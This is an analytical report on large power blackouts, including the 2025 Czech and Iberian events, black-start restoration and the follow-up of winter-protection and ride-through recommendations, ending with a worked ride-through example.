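| 11:51:08 | V411 trips while carrying about 1,200 MW | |
| 11:52 | Area has lost 340 to 440 MW of generation | 126.1% |
| 11:53 to 11:59 | More generation is lost | Up to 142.9% |
| 11:59:44 | Operator switches V208 off | |
| 11:59:47 | Last two links trip; island is short of 1,800 MW and collapses in under a second | |

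The trigger was a broken conductor. ERÚ's *Závěrečná zpráva* (2026), the final report of a working group led by the Czech energy regulator, traces the break to a joint that a crew had repaired badly in December 2024. N-1 security covers the loss of one line, and the forecast of 98.2% was just inside the limit, so something else must also have gone wrong to cause the blackout.

The other failure was the loss of generation. Martin Durčák, the head of the system operator ČEPS, said in Expats.cz's *More details emerge on Czech blackout, but questions remain* that the line failure would not have breached operating limits "if there hadn't been nearly simultaneous outages in other parts of the system". The forecast supports him. But the two failures were connected, although oEnergetice's *International experts confirm ČEPS analysis* (2026) calls the events "mutually independent". Within five seconds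 of the line's trip, four generating units detected a frequency deviation and switched to a control mode meant for a separated grid. According to ERÚ, several sources then reduced output or shut down, and solar plants disconnected because of their protection settings. In all, about 470 megawatts was lost.

One failure looks partly independent. The largest unit, at Ledvice, lost its boiler because a defective relay had left a steam valve stuck. The change of mode probably exposed an existing defect.

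**Planning** is a principal cause. A faulty repair started the event, and the security studies assumed that generators would keep running after the line was lost. Engineers at the Czech Technical University, who checked the working group's technical answers, recommended studying the transition after a failure as well as the state the grid settles into. ČEPS had followed the N-1 rule as written, so the criticism applies mainly to the rule. Ten 400-kilovolt lines were also out for planned work, but the studies had allowed for this, so it is a background condition.

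**Software** is also a principal cause if it includes the control logic inside power stations, because that logic switched the units to a different mode and some of them then lost output.

**Protection** is a contributing cause. The solar plants' settings made the shortage worse. The relay that opened the next link worked as set, at 144% of the rating after three seconds.

**Operators** were a contributory cause. An operator switched off V208, which had been overloaded for almost eight minutes, and an overloaded line can sag and short-circuit. But only two other links remained, and one was already at 115.5%, so switching V208 off was likely to overload that link further. The factual report attributes the disconnection to the operator, but ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), which summarises the final report, says only that "an overloaded 220 kV line was disconnected",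 which a reader could easily mistake for an automatic trip.

**Markets** are not among the causes found. ČEPS stopped cross-border intraday trading after the outage, and the working group proposed changing the settlement rules to give Czech providers more reason to help in an emergency, but both measures concern the response to the outage.

### Twelve inquiries compared

A category is marked principal if the inquiry treats it as a main cause, contributory if the inquiry says it made matters worse, and not found if it is absent from the main causes. Quotations come from the inquiries or their official summaries, except those for 1996, which come from the 2003 Task Force's account. The other entries summarize the findings. Italy has two rows because two bodies disagreed.

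| Event | Protection | Software | Operators | Planning | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1977 | Contributory: badly designed relay circuit | Not found | Principal: did not shed load in time | Principal: "undue complacency" | Not found |
| Western North America, August 1996 | Contributory: "incorrectly applied relays" | Not found | Contributory: "unaware" that the grid was insecure | Principal: no new operating studies, untrimmed trees | Not found |
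| North America, 2003 | Contributory: relays sped up the cascade | Principal: "inadequate situational awareness" | Contributory: failures to act "due to the other causes" | Principal: no "rigorous long-term planning studies" | Rejected: "neither a cause nor a contributing factor" |
| Italy, 2003 (operators' association) | Contributory: first line failed to reconnect | Not found | Principal: reacted too slowly | Contributory: trees, doubts about N-1 practice | Not found |
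| Italy, 2003 (Swiss government) | Not found | Not found | Contributory: slow to react | Not found | Principal: "unresolved conflict" with trading interests |
| South-western US, 2011 | Contributory: schemes not studied together | Principal: weak real-time tools | Contributory: waited for the first loss | Principal: weak next-day studies | Not found |
| India, 2012 | Contributory: relay took heavy load for a fault | Not found | Principal: states did not reduce overdrawing | Principal: too many lines out at once | Contributory: payment rule tolerated overdrawing |
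| Great Britain, 2019 | Contributory: small generators disconnected | Principal: unstable wind farm controls | Not found | Contributory: weak checks on new generators | Not found |
| California, 2020 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Principal: targets lagged behind evening demand | Contributory: day-ahead practices |
| Texas, 2021 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Principal: frozen equipment, failed fuel supply | Not found |
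| Iberia, 2025 | Principal: "cascade of overvoltage disconnections" | Contributory: some plants' controls "not aligned with system needs" | Contributory: damping measures raised the voltage | Principal: reactors "operated manually", fixed power factor | Contributory: "no economic consequence" |
| Czech Republic, 2025 | Contributory: solar plants' settings | Principal: control mode changes cut output | Contributory: switched off V208 | Principal: faulty repair, static security studies | Not found |

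Planning is a principal cause in nine of the twelve rows and a contributory cause in two more. The count is high partly because of how the categories are defined, since almost any failure can be traced in part to an earlier decision. It would be lower if maintenance had its own column.

Protection is the principal cause in only one row but appears in nine, usually because it turned a local problem into a large one. Software is the principal cause in four rows, and all but one of its appearances are from after 2003, which may only mean that grids now contain more software. Operators are the principal cause in three rows and a contributory cause in six.

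Only the Swiss report lists markets as a principal cause. Markets are marked as a contributory cause for India, California and Spain, which had quite different market designs. In each, the rules failed to discourage behaviour that endangered the grid: drawing more power than scheduled in India, booking too little power in California, and ignoring a reactive-power target in Spain.

Assigning a blackout to one category can be hard even when the inquiry is clear about what happened. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) attributes that blackout to operating the grid above its 420-kilovolt limit, which made all the transformers between the 400- and 110-kilovolt networks trip. This suggests a failure by operators, but it would be a failure of planning if they had already used every device that could lower the voltage. The report therefore assesses the available means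 of voltage control separately.

### The eight common factors

The Task Force compared the 2003 blackout with the North American blackouts of 1965, 1977, 1982, 1996 (when there were two) and 1998, and with the near-collapses of voltage in the summer of 1999. It listed eight factors that the 2003 blackout shared with some of these events.

| Factor | Where it recurs after August 2003 |
|---|---|
| Lines touching trees | Italy 2003 |
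| Overestimated reactive output of generators | Iberia 2025, for absorption instead of supply |
| Operators unable to see the whole grid | Europe 2006, south-western US 2011 |
| Operation outside safe limits | Europe 2006, south-western US 2011, India 2012, North Macedonia 2025 |
| Poorly coordinated protection | South-western US 2011, India 2012, South Australia 2016, Great Britain 2019, Iberia 2025, Czech Republic 2025 |
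| Ineffective communication | Italy 2003, Europe 2006, south-western US 2011; procedures only in the Czech Republic |
| Lack of safety nets | India 2012, South Australia 2016, Iberia 2025 and Czech Republic 2025, where nets existed but did not work |
| Inadequate training | Europe 2006; the Czech panel recommended more joint training |

Poorly coordinated protection settings are the most common cause. In earlier cases they were mostly on lines and large generators, but since 2016 they have mostly been on wind farms, solar plants and other small generators, which are harder for a system operator to check.

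Earlier inquiries found that safety nets were missing, while later ones found that they were unsuitable. In the Czech island, for example, load shedding was in place, but the shortage was too large and the frequency fell at up to 3.5 hertz per second.

The Task Force noted that in outages of the 1990s and earlier, some generators ran at a fixed power factor and did not help when the voltage fell. Earlier investigators had recommended agreements setting out each generator's duty to supply reactive power, and monitoring to check that it did. Spanish wind and solar plants were also running at a fixed power factor in 2025, when the voltage rose.

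Trees have almost disappeared as a cause of large blackouts, which is some evidence that the lessons of an inquiry can last. But the Texas and California blackouts fit none of the eight factors well, because the list came from failures of transmission grids and those two were shortages of generation. A checklist drawn from past blackouts is likely to miss new kinds of failure.

### Why the comparison is rough

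Some of the differences between rows come from the investigators' instructions. The Italian regulator had to attribute responsibility, and the 2003 Task Force tied causes to duties. ENTSO-E's panels leave liability aside, so they tend to name mechanisms, such as "no reactive power reaction on voltage changes", where the Task Force would have named whoever allowed it. No row after 2012 lists operators as a principal cause. Control rooms may have improved, but investigators may also have become more reluctant to blame individuals.

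The inquiries also describe causes in different terms. The operators' association named "primary causes" for Italy, the North Macedonia report separates "root causes" from "contributing factors", and the Iberian panel drew a tree of causes and declined to pick one. The marks for Iberia therefore depend on judging which branches matter most, and another reader could reasonably move two or three marks.

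The famous blackouts are also a biased sample. A secure grid survives single failures, so a blackout large enough to get an international inquiry almost always took several. Choosing these cases therefore nearly guarantees a finding of "a combination of factors". Estimating how often each weakness is present without causing harm would require reports on near misses, which are seldom written.

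## Examining how power was restored

The harm a blackout causes depends partly on how long customers go without power. A grid that has shut down is slow to restore because most power stations need electricity to start. Engineers can bring in power from a neighbouring grid that is still running, or restart from stations that need no outside supply, which is called black start. Many large restorations combine the two.

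### Black start, step by step

Operators begin with a station that can start itself. Hydroelectric stations suit this well because they need only enough power to open the water gates and magnetise the generator, which batteries or a small diesel engine can supply. A coal-fired station has to run large pumps and fans before it can generate, so operators usually use the hydro station early on to send power to a bigger station nearby.

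To extend supply from a lone generator, operators have to energise a line that nobody is drawing power from. At 400 kilovolts, such a line produces very roughly 0.6 megavars of reactive power per kilometre, so 100 kilometres would push about 60 megavars into the generator. If the generator cannot absorb that much, the voltage rises until protection trips the generator. Energising the line at 80% of normal voltage reduces the reactive power to about 38 megavars.

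Operators then reconnect customers in small blocks. Suppose a single 100-megawatt hydro unit, storing 300 megawatt-seconds in its rotation, supplies an isolated part of the grid. Connecting 10 megawatts makes the frequency fall at 50 × 10 / (2 × 300), or 0.83 hertz per second, until the turbine responds. Hydro turbines respond slowly because the water in their pipes has to speed up, so the frequency could drop by more than a hertz and trip the unit. A common rule of thumb limits each block to about 5% of the running capacity. Operators also have to guess how much power each block will draw. After hours without power, refrigerators and heaters switch on together, and a feeder that drew 5 megawatts before the blackout may draw 10 at first.

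One station in the island, the frequency master, adjusts its output to hold the frequency while the others follow a set output. Solar panels can make this impossible. Suppose the frequency master is a hydro unit supplying 40 megawatts, and a few minutes after the voltage returns, rooftop panels on the same feeders restart and produce 25 megawatts. The unit has to drop to 15 megawatts, possibly below the level at which it runs steadily. If the panels produce more than the customers use, the frequency rises until equipment trips.

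Finally, operators join the islands. The islands' voltages and frequencies must nearly match, and their voltage waves must be in step when the breaker closes. If the frequencies differ by 0.1 hertz, one wave gains 36 degrees on the other every second, so an operator has just over half a second to close the breaker within 10 degrees of a perfect match. A relay stops the breaker from closing outside that window, because closing at the wrong moment can damage generators and trip both islands.

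Re-energising from a neighbour avoids much of this difficulty. The neighbouring grid is so large that an extra 10 megawatts barely changes its frequency, so operators can connect bigger blocks of demand. They still have to control the voltage on long, empty lines, and they need a neighbour with power to spare. Regions far from the border have to wait.

### Why people do most of the work

Turbine governors and the relays that check synchronism act automatically, but operators usually choose the route and the order of connection. They often cannot be sure of the condition of the equipment. A breaker may have opened because of a fault that is still there, and a substation may have stopped sending data. Substation batteries last only a limited number of hours, after which someone may have to drive to the site to operate the switches.

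To connect customers, the system operator has to telephone the distribution companies, ask them to connect a block of a certain size and wait for confirmation. Each restoration also starts from a different position, because the available stations depend on reservoir levels and maintenance, and the amount of solar power on the feeders depends on the time of day.

### Iberia, April 2025

The times below come mainly from PAC World's *Spain/Portugal blackout*. The number of islands comes from the trade publication Power Peak Digest, and the shares of demand come from a decree-law in Spain's official gazette, the BOE (2025).

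| Time, 28–29 April 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Both grids collapse |
| 12:35 and 12:43 | Portugal requests black start at two power stations |
| 12:44 | First line from France is live again |
| 13:04 | Link from Morocco is live again |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two islands are running |
| 18:36 | First line between Spain and Portugal is live again |
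| 00:00 | Spain has 61% of its demand back |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | Spain has 99.95% of its demand back |

According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), Spain began restoration with support from France and Morocco and added black start later, while Portugal began with black start and later took support from Spain. Portugal had little choice but to begin this way, since Spain is its only neighbour on land. Spain had a live line from France 11 minutes after the collapse, whereas Portugal took more than three and a half hours to form its first electrical island. Portugal still finished first, but it had less than a quarter as much load to reconnect.

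Spain restored power from three main areas. Power Magazine reports that attempts to build up from local stations failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, the Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, and operators had to re-energise those regions from neighbouring ones. Some black-start units were difficult to start. Operators also struggled to keep islands stable because they could not control the renewable generation inside them and often could not see what small generators were producing. Restoration began at midday in sunny weather, close to the worst time for this problem.

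Voice communications failed at distribution companies and generators. The system operators' own systems kept working, but this was of limited use because an instruction to connect a block of customers requires a working telephone at both ends.

Early announcements made the restoration look further along than it was. The German university FAU (2025) records that at around 17:00 Red Eléctrica announced the return of power in ten regions, including Galicia and Andalusia. Only 61% of demand was back by midnight, so the announcement can only have referred to parts of those regions. The end time also depends on the measure used. Red Eléctrica had energised all its substations by 04:00, customers had nearly all their power by 07:00, and the formal end came at 14:36. Demand is the fairest measure, because a household has no power while its feeder is off, even if the substation is live.

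By any of these measures, Spain recovered quickly for a country that had lost its whole grid. Italy took about 18 hours in 2003 to restore power to its last region, Sicily, and New York City alone took about 25 hours in 1977. ENTSO-E, the operators' own association, congratulated both Iberian operators on their rapid recovery in the press release that set up the expert panel. The praise was reasonable, but it came before anyone had investigated.

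### The Spanish regulator's inspection

In November 2025 a royal decree ordered the regulator, CNMC, to inspect every participant's ability to restore power. *Reforma antiapagones* (2025), a note by the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo, gives the deadline as 7 August 2026 and lists self-starting stations, combined-cycle gas plants and distribution networks as the priorities.

*Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) describes CNMC's report of 30 September 2026, in which the regulator called the recovery "swift and effective" but warned that nobody had ever tested the whole process. Some power stations named in the plans were unavailable when operators needed them, so others had to take their place. CNMC wants Red Eléctrica to monitor the essential stations more closely, keep their planned outages from overlapping, and make sure it hears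 of problems well in advance. *La investigación del apagón de la CNMC* (Qué!, 2026) adds that the inspection found outdated plans.

The finding about unavailable stations is more serious. "Never fully tested" would be true of most grids, because nobody can rehearse a national restoration in full without switching the country off. Keeping a list of stations that are ready to start is much easier. If two stations in a region are each out of service 20% of the time, independently, both will be out 4% of the time. If their owners schedule maintenance for the same weeks, both can be out nearly 20% of the time.

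The evidence is also narrower than the decree's wording. González says CNMC inspected nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company, and he mentions no gas plants. CNMC's earlier *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) shows that regulation had lagged too. Spain's restoration procedure dated from 2009, and in March 2026 there were still only draft rules on which stations must provide black start, how they would be paid for it and how they would be periodically tested.

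### South Australia and Chile

Contracted black start services can fail when they are needed. When South Australia lost power in September 2016, the Australian Energy Market Operator had two restart services under contract in the state, and neither worked. At Quarantine power station, the switching sequence that staff used prevented the main unit from starting. At Mintaro, the diesel generator meant to supply the starting power broke down. Operators restored supply mainly through the link to Victoria. The first customers had power again in less than three hours, and by midnight 80 to 90% of the load that the damaged grid could supply was back.

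If South Australia's two restart services had each been 90% reliable and their failures independent, both would fail only once in a hundred attempts. The state was either very unlucky or, more probably, relying on services that were less dependable than the contracts implied. The failure at Quarantine suggests why, because a station can start in a test but fail when the surrounding switches are in different positions. In 2020 Australia's rule-maker created a framework for physically testing the route from a restart station into the grid. In Texas, most black-start units failed or lost output at some point during the February 2021 freeze, when operators would have needed them if the grid had collapsed.

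Chile's blackout of 25 February 2025 affected nearly the whole population, and most homes had power again by about midnight. The national system operator's failure analysis reported that problems with the SCADA system at Transelec, the country's largest transmission company, hampered remote switching during the restoration. The system operator directed the restoration and had its own reasons to blame Transelec's software, so its view of how much delay the problems caused should be treated with more caution than its report that they occurred.

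### Recommendations that repeat older rules

Much of what the European panel recommends on restoration was already in European rules. The EU's emergency and restoration code dates from 2017, and its communication requirement took effect in December 2022, more than two years before the Iberian blackout.

| Panel's recommendation, 2026 | Earlier European rule | Iberia, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic black-start and island tests every three years | Black-start test at least every three years | Several units and islands failed |
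| 24 hours of voice and telemetry, independent of public networks | 24 hours of voice communication on backup power | Voice failed at distribution companies and generators |
| Joint drills every three years with distribution companies and key users | Regular training between neighbouring system operators | No test of the whole process |
| Clear rules for reconnecting small solar plants | System operators set the conditions for automatic connection | Uncontrolled output upset islands |

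The panel's versions of the tests and drills are stricter in places. Its tests would use different generator modes and particular loads, such as hydro pumps or batteries. Digital Substation adds that owners would repeat them after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection. The drills would cover the tasks that islands depend on, including the frequency master role and how quickly operators connect customers.

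The communications record is the clearest sign that somebody had not followed the earlier version, but the 2017 rule covers only companies with a designated role in the defence or restoration plans, and some of the companies whose telephones failed may not have had one. For testing, the more likely explanation is that Spain never finished the national rules needed to apply the European one. Either way, repeating a binding rule as a voluntary recommendation will achieve little unless regulators check compliance. CNMC's opinion on the draft decree describes an inspection that it would update every three years, which would be a better guarantee than the recommendation.

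### How far software could help

Software could calculate the largest safe block of load for each island, predict the voltage on a line before anyone energises it, and estimate how much solar power will return with a feeder, all faster than a person with a table and a telephone. Saving one hour while half of Spain's load was still off would have supplied about 12,800 more megawatt-hours. Operators would also have time to check the software's advice, because most restoration steps are minutes apart, unlike events in the cascade.

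The main difficulty in automating restoration is the data, since one line with the wrong status was enough to stop MISO's state estimator in 2003. A person can telephone the substation, notice that the answer is odd and send a crew. In Chile, software that relied on Transelec's SCADA system would have had trouble when operators most needed help. Mistakes also set restoration back, because an island that collapses has to start again with emptier batteries.

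These objections apply much more strongly to software that operates switches than to software that advises. Advisory software could run on its own backup power and accept readings that operators type in from telephone calls. Operators would still decide each step, and they could practise with the tool in the joint drills, where its errors would do no harm. Even a simple register showing which black-start stations are ready today would have dealt with CNMC's complaint about unavailable stations, without having to choose any switching steps.

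## Tracking whether recommendations were carried out: winter protection of power plants

A recommendation can stall at several points, as black-start testing did in Spain. Tracing a recommendation through five stages can show where it stalled.

| Stage | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | Specific wording that someone can later check | A general call for "better coordination" |
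| Assigned | A named organisation with the power and money to act | "All utilities should" |
| Made binding | A rule with a deadline, an inspector and a penalty | A guideline, or a rule from which owners can exempt themselves |
| Carried out | Inspections by someone other than the owner | A plan on file or a signed declaration |
| Tested by a later event | Equipment that works in conditions as severe as before | A few quiet years |

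Owners sometimes carry out recommendations that nobody has made binding. Completed work can also be undone. A crew may insulate a pipe one autumn and remove the insulation for a repair two years later, so any evidence that owners carried out the work needs a date.

### From voluntary advice to enforceable standards

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* (2006), investigators had found the causes of the 2003 blackout "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages. Earlier inquiries had also made recommendations, but no organisation had the job of tracking what became of them, so the Task Force recommended public tracking. The covering letter to its 2004 report put mandatory rules with substantial penalties ahead of everything else. Until 2005, a US power company that broke NERC's reliability standards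 risked criticism from its peers but no fine.

Congress provided for enforceable reliability standards in the Energy Policy Act, which the president signed on 8 August 2005. The law lets FERC certify one organisation to write and enforce the standards, with fines that at first could reach $1 million per violation per day. FERC certified NERC in 2006, and the first 83 standards became enforceable in June 2007. The standards also apply in Texas, whose grid is otherwise largely outside FERC's control, but they do not cover gas wells.

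FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to write one on a given subject, but it cannot write the text itself. Industry experts draft each standard and companies vote on it, so an unpopular requirement can take several rounds of voting.

### What the Task Force counted as done

The Task Force stayed in place to check on its 46 recommendations. It treated a recommendation that needed continuing work as implemented if the responsible organisation had made substantial progress, had a plan and timeline for the rest, and worked under an authority's oversight. A recommendation for a new standard counted as implemented only once regulators had approved the standard.

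The 14 recommendations on institutions had 24 parts. The Task Force wrote that 14 parts were complete, but its table lists 13 as complete, one as awaiting regulatory approval and ten as unfinished. The Task Force probably counted the one awaiting approval as complete.

Some of the completed work differed from what the Task Force had recommended. The Task Force had asked for an independent study of how competition affected reliability. The two governments instead invited papers from industry leaders and other experts, including grid owners and operators, and held two workshops. The Task Force counted the recommendation as fully implemented. It had also recommended an independent review of how to structure the new reliability organisation. Officials read some studies from the late 1990s and decided they were enough, and the Task Force required no further action.

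It also required no further action to protect operators from liability for shedding load, although in the United States this protection rested partly on the informal views of some state regulators. A count of completed recommendations is therefore not enough, and the reader also has to compare the actions taken with what the inquiry asked for.

### How cold stops a power station

The pipes outside a power station's furnace or turbine can freeze in cold weather even while the furnace or turbine stays hot. Sensing lines, thin pipes of nearly still water that carry pressure to a measuring device, are among the most vulnerable. If the water freezes, the device sends a false reading and the control system may shut the station down. Many stations in Texas are built in the open air to shed heat in summer, which leaves these pipes exposed.

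Owners can protect pipes from freezing with insulation, windbreaks and heat tracing, which uses electric cables to warm the pipes. Heat tracing can fail without anyone noticing. Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* describes panels that showed the state of a circuit with a single light, which could itself burn out. Some owners now send the condition of each circuit to the control room.

Cold can also cut off a power station's fuel. Gas wells and processing equipment freeze just as homes need the most gas for heating, and pipeline and distribution companies stop supplying stations that have not paid for guaranteed delivery.

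### Four freezes, from 1989 to 2022

In December 1989 a freeze forced the Texas grid to disconnect customers. The following year, staff of the state's utility commission advised all utilities to check their stations every autumn, repair faulty freeze protection before winter, maintain insulation and heat tracing, and train staff for cold weather. The advice was specific enough to check whether utilities had followed it, but it was not binding, and no one was responsible for enforcing it.

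The table gives the generation that was unavailable at the worst moment, the load that operators disconnected, and the causes of the generator failures according to the official inquiries.

| Event | Area | Generation unavailable (MW) | Load disconnected (MW) | Freezing and fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1989 | Texas | About 11,800 | About 1,700 | No comparable figure |
| February 2011 | Texas | About 14,700 | 4,000 | 67% directly from weather, at least 12% indirectly, including fuel |
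| February 2021 (Uri) | Texas and the south-central US | 61,305 | 23,418 | 44% freezing, 31% fuel |
| December 2022 (Elliott) | Eastern North America | 90,500 | 5,400 | 31% freezing, 24% fuel |

The percentages for 2011 cover the wider south-western United States. The areas differ in size, so comparing megawatts does not show which storm was worst. In Texas, about a third of the generating fleet was unavailable at the worst point in 2011 and nearly half in 2021. During Elliott, about 13% of a much larger fleet was unavailable.

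The inquiry by FERC and NERC into the 2011 freeze found that owners had let the 1990 measures lapse and that many of the generators that failed in 1989 had failed again. Its advice on inspections, insulation, heat tracing and training closely resembled the commission staff's advice from 21 years earlier. NERC then published a voluntary guideline. After another freeze in January 2018, federal investigators recommended a mandatory standard, but NERC was still drafting it when Winter Storm Uri arrived in February 2021.

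The Uri inquiry again recommended that owners identify and protect the components most likely to freeze, and this time it set out the mandatory standards it wanted. It also found that about four-fifths of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the minimum in the stations' own specifications. The proportion was about the same in Elliott, according to Energy Central. Poor maintenance or unrealistic ratings were therefore a bigger problem than the severity of the storms.

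After Elliott, investigators told NERC and the industry to finish the standards recommended after Uri. Freezing and fuel problems caused 55% of the failures in Elliott, down from about 75% in Uri. The drop is weak evidence of progress because mechanical and electrical faults, which caused another 41% in Elliott, became more common as the temperature fell, so cold was probably behind some of them too.

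Goggin (2026), a consultant who testified to Congress, attributed 63% of the unplanned outages in Elliott and 55% in Uri to gas-fired stations. Many of those stations had gas but had frozen equipment or other faults, so these figures are not the share of outages caused by fuel problems.

### The mandatory cold-weather standards

| Standard | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| EOP-011-2 | In force April 2023 | Owners must have a cold-weather plan, inspect equipment yearly and train staff |
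| EOP-012-1 | Approved February 2023 | Sets a temperature at which each station must be able to run |
| EOP-012-2 | In force October 2024 | Adds a system for correcting faults |
| EOP-012-3 | In force October 2025 | Tightens deadlines and exemptions |

FERC approved the first version of EOP-012 even though it found that the standard did not make clear which stations it covered and set no firm deadlines. It ordered NERC to improve the text, and did so again with the second version. This put weak rules in place early, when rejecting them would have left owners with even fewer requirements.

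The standard's main weakness was its exemptions. An owner could claim one by declaring a constraint, meaning that no practical fix existed, but the definition of a constraint included ambiguous wording about cost. The third version removed that wording and required NERC and its regional bodies to validate each exemption and review it every 36 months. NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025) found that most exemptions were for wind and solar plants, probably because of ice on blades and snow on panels. Ice and snow are more convincing reasons than cost, since owners of these plants reported that nobody sells a workable fix.

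Under the third version, owners have 24 months to repair existing freeze protection and 48 months to install new equipment. An owner that discovered a need for new equipment when the standard took effect could have until about October 2029 to install it, nearly 40 years after the 1989 freeze. Stations that enter service in October 2027 or later must comply from their first day.

Owners calculate the required temperature from hourly readings for December to February since 2000. It is the level that only 0.2% of those readings fall below. A winter has about 2,160 hours, so a station would on average see about four hours a year below its limit. But those hours come in clusters, and neighbouring stations get them at the same time. Winter Storm Elliott brought about 25 such hours to Knoxville, Tennessee, nearly six winters' worth. Power Magazine reports that Brad Burns of EPRI regards the limit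 as a minimum for compliance, not a design target.

NERC's data also show that reported compliance does not necessarily mean better performance. Owners had plans to correct faults for only about 3% of winter capacity, which NERC took as a sign that little capacity was inoperable, yet forced outages in the winter of 2024–25 were similar to those in past winters. NERC also wanted to check how some owners in the southern states had calculated their temperature limits, since a limit set too high makes compliance easier.

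Texas went further in checking. A 2021 state law required weather protection, with fines of up to $1 million a day, and the system operator, ERCOT, carried out 4,079 inspections over four winters and three summers. Inspectors can still miss parts. In February 2025 a transformer at a Texas power station tripped because a component that adjusts its voltage was low on oil. The owner had left that component off its list of critical parts, and nobody acted in time on a low-oil alarm that had reached a remote control centre the day before.

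### What the 2026 review found

From late January to early February 2026, Winter Storms Fern and Gianna brought prolonged cold to much of the United States. In September 2026, FERC and NERC reported that generator outages were similar to those of January 2025 and smaller than in earlier storms. FERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* puts that month's peak at 71,022 megawatts, about a fifth less than in Elliott, even though the figure includes Texas and Elliott's does not. The headline *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms* (Howland, 2026) is therefore fair compared with Elliott but not with the year before.

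The improvement was larger on some grids. PJM, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, lost nearly 47,000 megawatts at the worst point of Elliott. When its demand peaked at 140,049 megawatts on 29 January 2026, outages averaged 18,000 to 19,000 megawatts. In Texas, outages of gas, coal, nuclear, hydroelectric and battery plants peaked above 30,000 megawatts during Uri and at 8,000 to 10,000 megawatts during three storms in 2024 and 2025.

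The review credits lessons from earlier storms, decisions to bring generators online ahead of the cold, better preparation, NERC's standards, and emergency orders from the energy secretary. Howland adds power transfers between regions. Better protection and earlier starts could make fewer stations fail. Transfers and emergency orders mostly help a grid cope with failed stations, so they could explain why nobody had to disconnect customers but not why generator outages fell.

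Milder weather could explain both. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, told Congress that Fern was less cold than forecast and that closed schools and businesses had lowered demand. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) gives similar reasons why demand in Texas was below its forecast. But the cold was still severe in some regions. Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026) reports that PJM's area had its longest severe cold since the 1990s, and that demand on two of the days was among its ten highest winter peaks. In New England, temperatures from 23 January to 10 February averaged 11 degrees Fahrenheit below normal, according to ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026).

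The weather is a stronger explanation in Texas, where none of the later storms was as cold as Uri, but even there it can't explain everything. Most of the freezing failures in 2021 happened above the stations' rated temperatures, and a station that failed at −8 degrees Celsius that year but ran at −8 in 2025 has improved. Regulators could test this by publishing failure rates at equal temperatures for each storm.

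The U.S. Department of Energy issued 20 emergency orders, which among other things allowed generators to exceed environmental limits, but the role of these orders is disputed. The department's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts, Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* credits them with preventing blackouts and reports that more than 100 local organisations used backup power under them. Goggin (2026), in *Winter Storm Fern Shows the Value of Transmission and Diverse Generation*, counters that the coal stations the department had ordered to stay open gave little support. Both have a stake, since the department was assessing its own orders and Goggin argues for more transmission lines. Nobody has published a simulation of what would have happened without the orders.

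During Fern, grid operators declared 26 energy emergencies, two of them at the highest level, which is one step from disconnecting customers. Robb called the storm a near miss.

### Why owners ignored the advice, and what changed

Before 2021, the owner of a Texas power plant had little financial reason to prepare for a freeze. During the 2011 freeze, the grid operator had customers disconnected for about seven and a half hours, while the wholesale price was capped at $3,000 a megawatt-hour. A 100-megawatt plant that was down for that whole period lost about $2.25 million in sales. That is about $107,000 a year over the 21 years since the previous such freeze, which could easily be less than the cost of maintaining insulation and heat tracing. The customers who lost power bore most of the harm, and no regulator fined the owner.

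Long gaps between freezes made this worse. Few of the staff who had dealt with frozen pipes in 1989 would still have been working at the plants in 2011. Texas also broke up its integrated utilities around 2002, so some of the companies that received the 1990 advice no longer owned power stations.

Winter Storm Uri gave owners stronger reasons to protect their plants. It lasted days, the price cap had tripled, and more than 200 people died. Texas passed its winterization law within four months. After Elliott, PJM charged about $1.8 billion to generators that had failed to deliver power, though a settlement later reduced the amount. Owners faced fines, inspections and lost revenue at around the same time, so the outage figures cannot show which led them to act. The latest federal standard was probably not the main reason, because outages were already down in January 2025, nine months before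 it took effect.

Recommendations on fuel have made much less progress. Freeze protection for gas equipment is still voluntary in most of North America, so recommendations about it remain at the second stage, with companies that no one can compel to act. Federal standards now require grid companies to spare critical gas facilities when they disconnect customers, which addresses one mistake made in Texas in 2021. Some plant owners have arranged backup fuel themselves. Oglethorpe Power, a Georgia cooperative, planned to convert four gas turbines to burn diesel as well, and to store enough on site for about 70 hours at full output. In 2026 the federal review again recommended more gas infrastructure and better coordination between the gas and electricity industries. *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain* (Walton, 2026) reports that in November NERC still saw serious risks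 for the coming winter.

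## Following up recommendations on ride-through, protection settings and voltage control

Investigators have had to repeat their recommendations on ride-through, the ability of equipment to stay connected through a brief disturbance, for wind farms, small generators, solar panels and now data centres. They have had to do so even though ride-through often takes only a change of settings, which owners should find easier than buying insulation and heating cables to protect a power station from frost.

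### Reading a ride-through curve

A ride-through requirement sets the shortest time that equipment must stay connected at each level of voltage or frequency. On a graph of voltage against time, these limits form a curve. Equipment must stay connected while a disturbance is inside the curve and may disconnect once it is outside. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) includes a curve for data centres, and rules for generators take the same form.

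| Voltage, as a share of nominal | Shortest time the data centre must stay connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| 110% to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No time limit |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

If a short circuit lowers the voltage at a data centre to 60% of nominal for 0.3 seconds, the data centre must stay connected, because the minimum ride-through time at that voltage is half a second. It could disconnect if the dip lasted 0.7 seconds, or if the voltage fell to 40% for the same 0.3 seconds.

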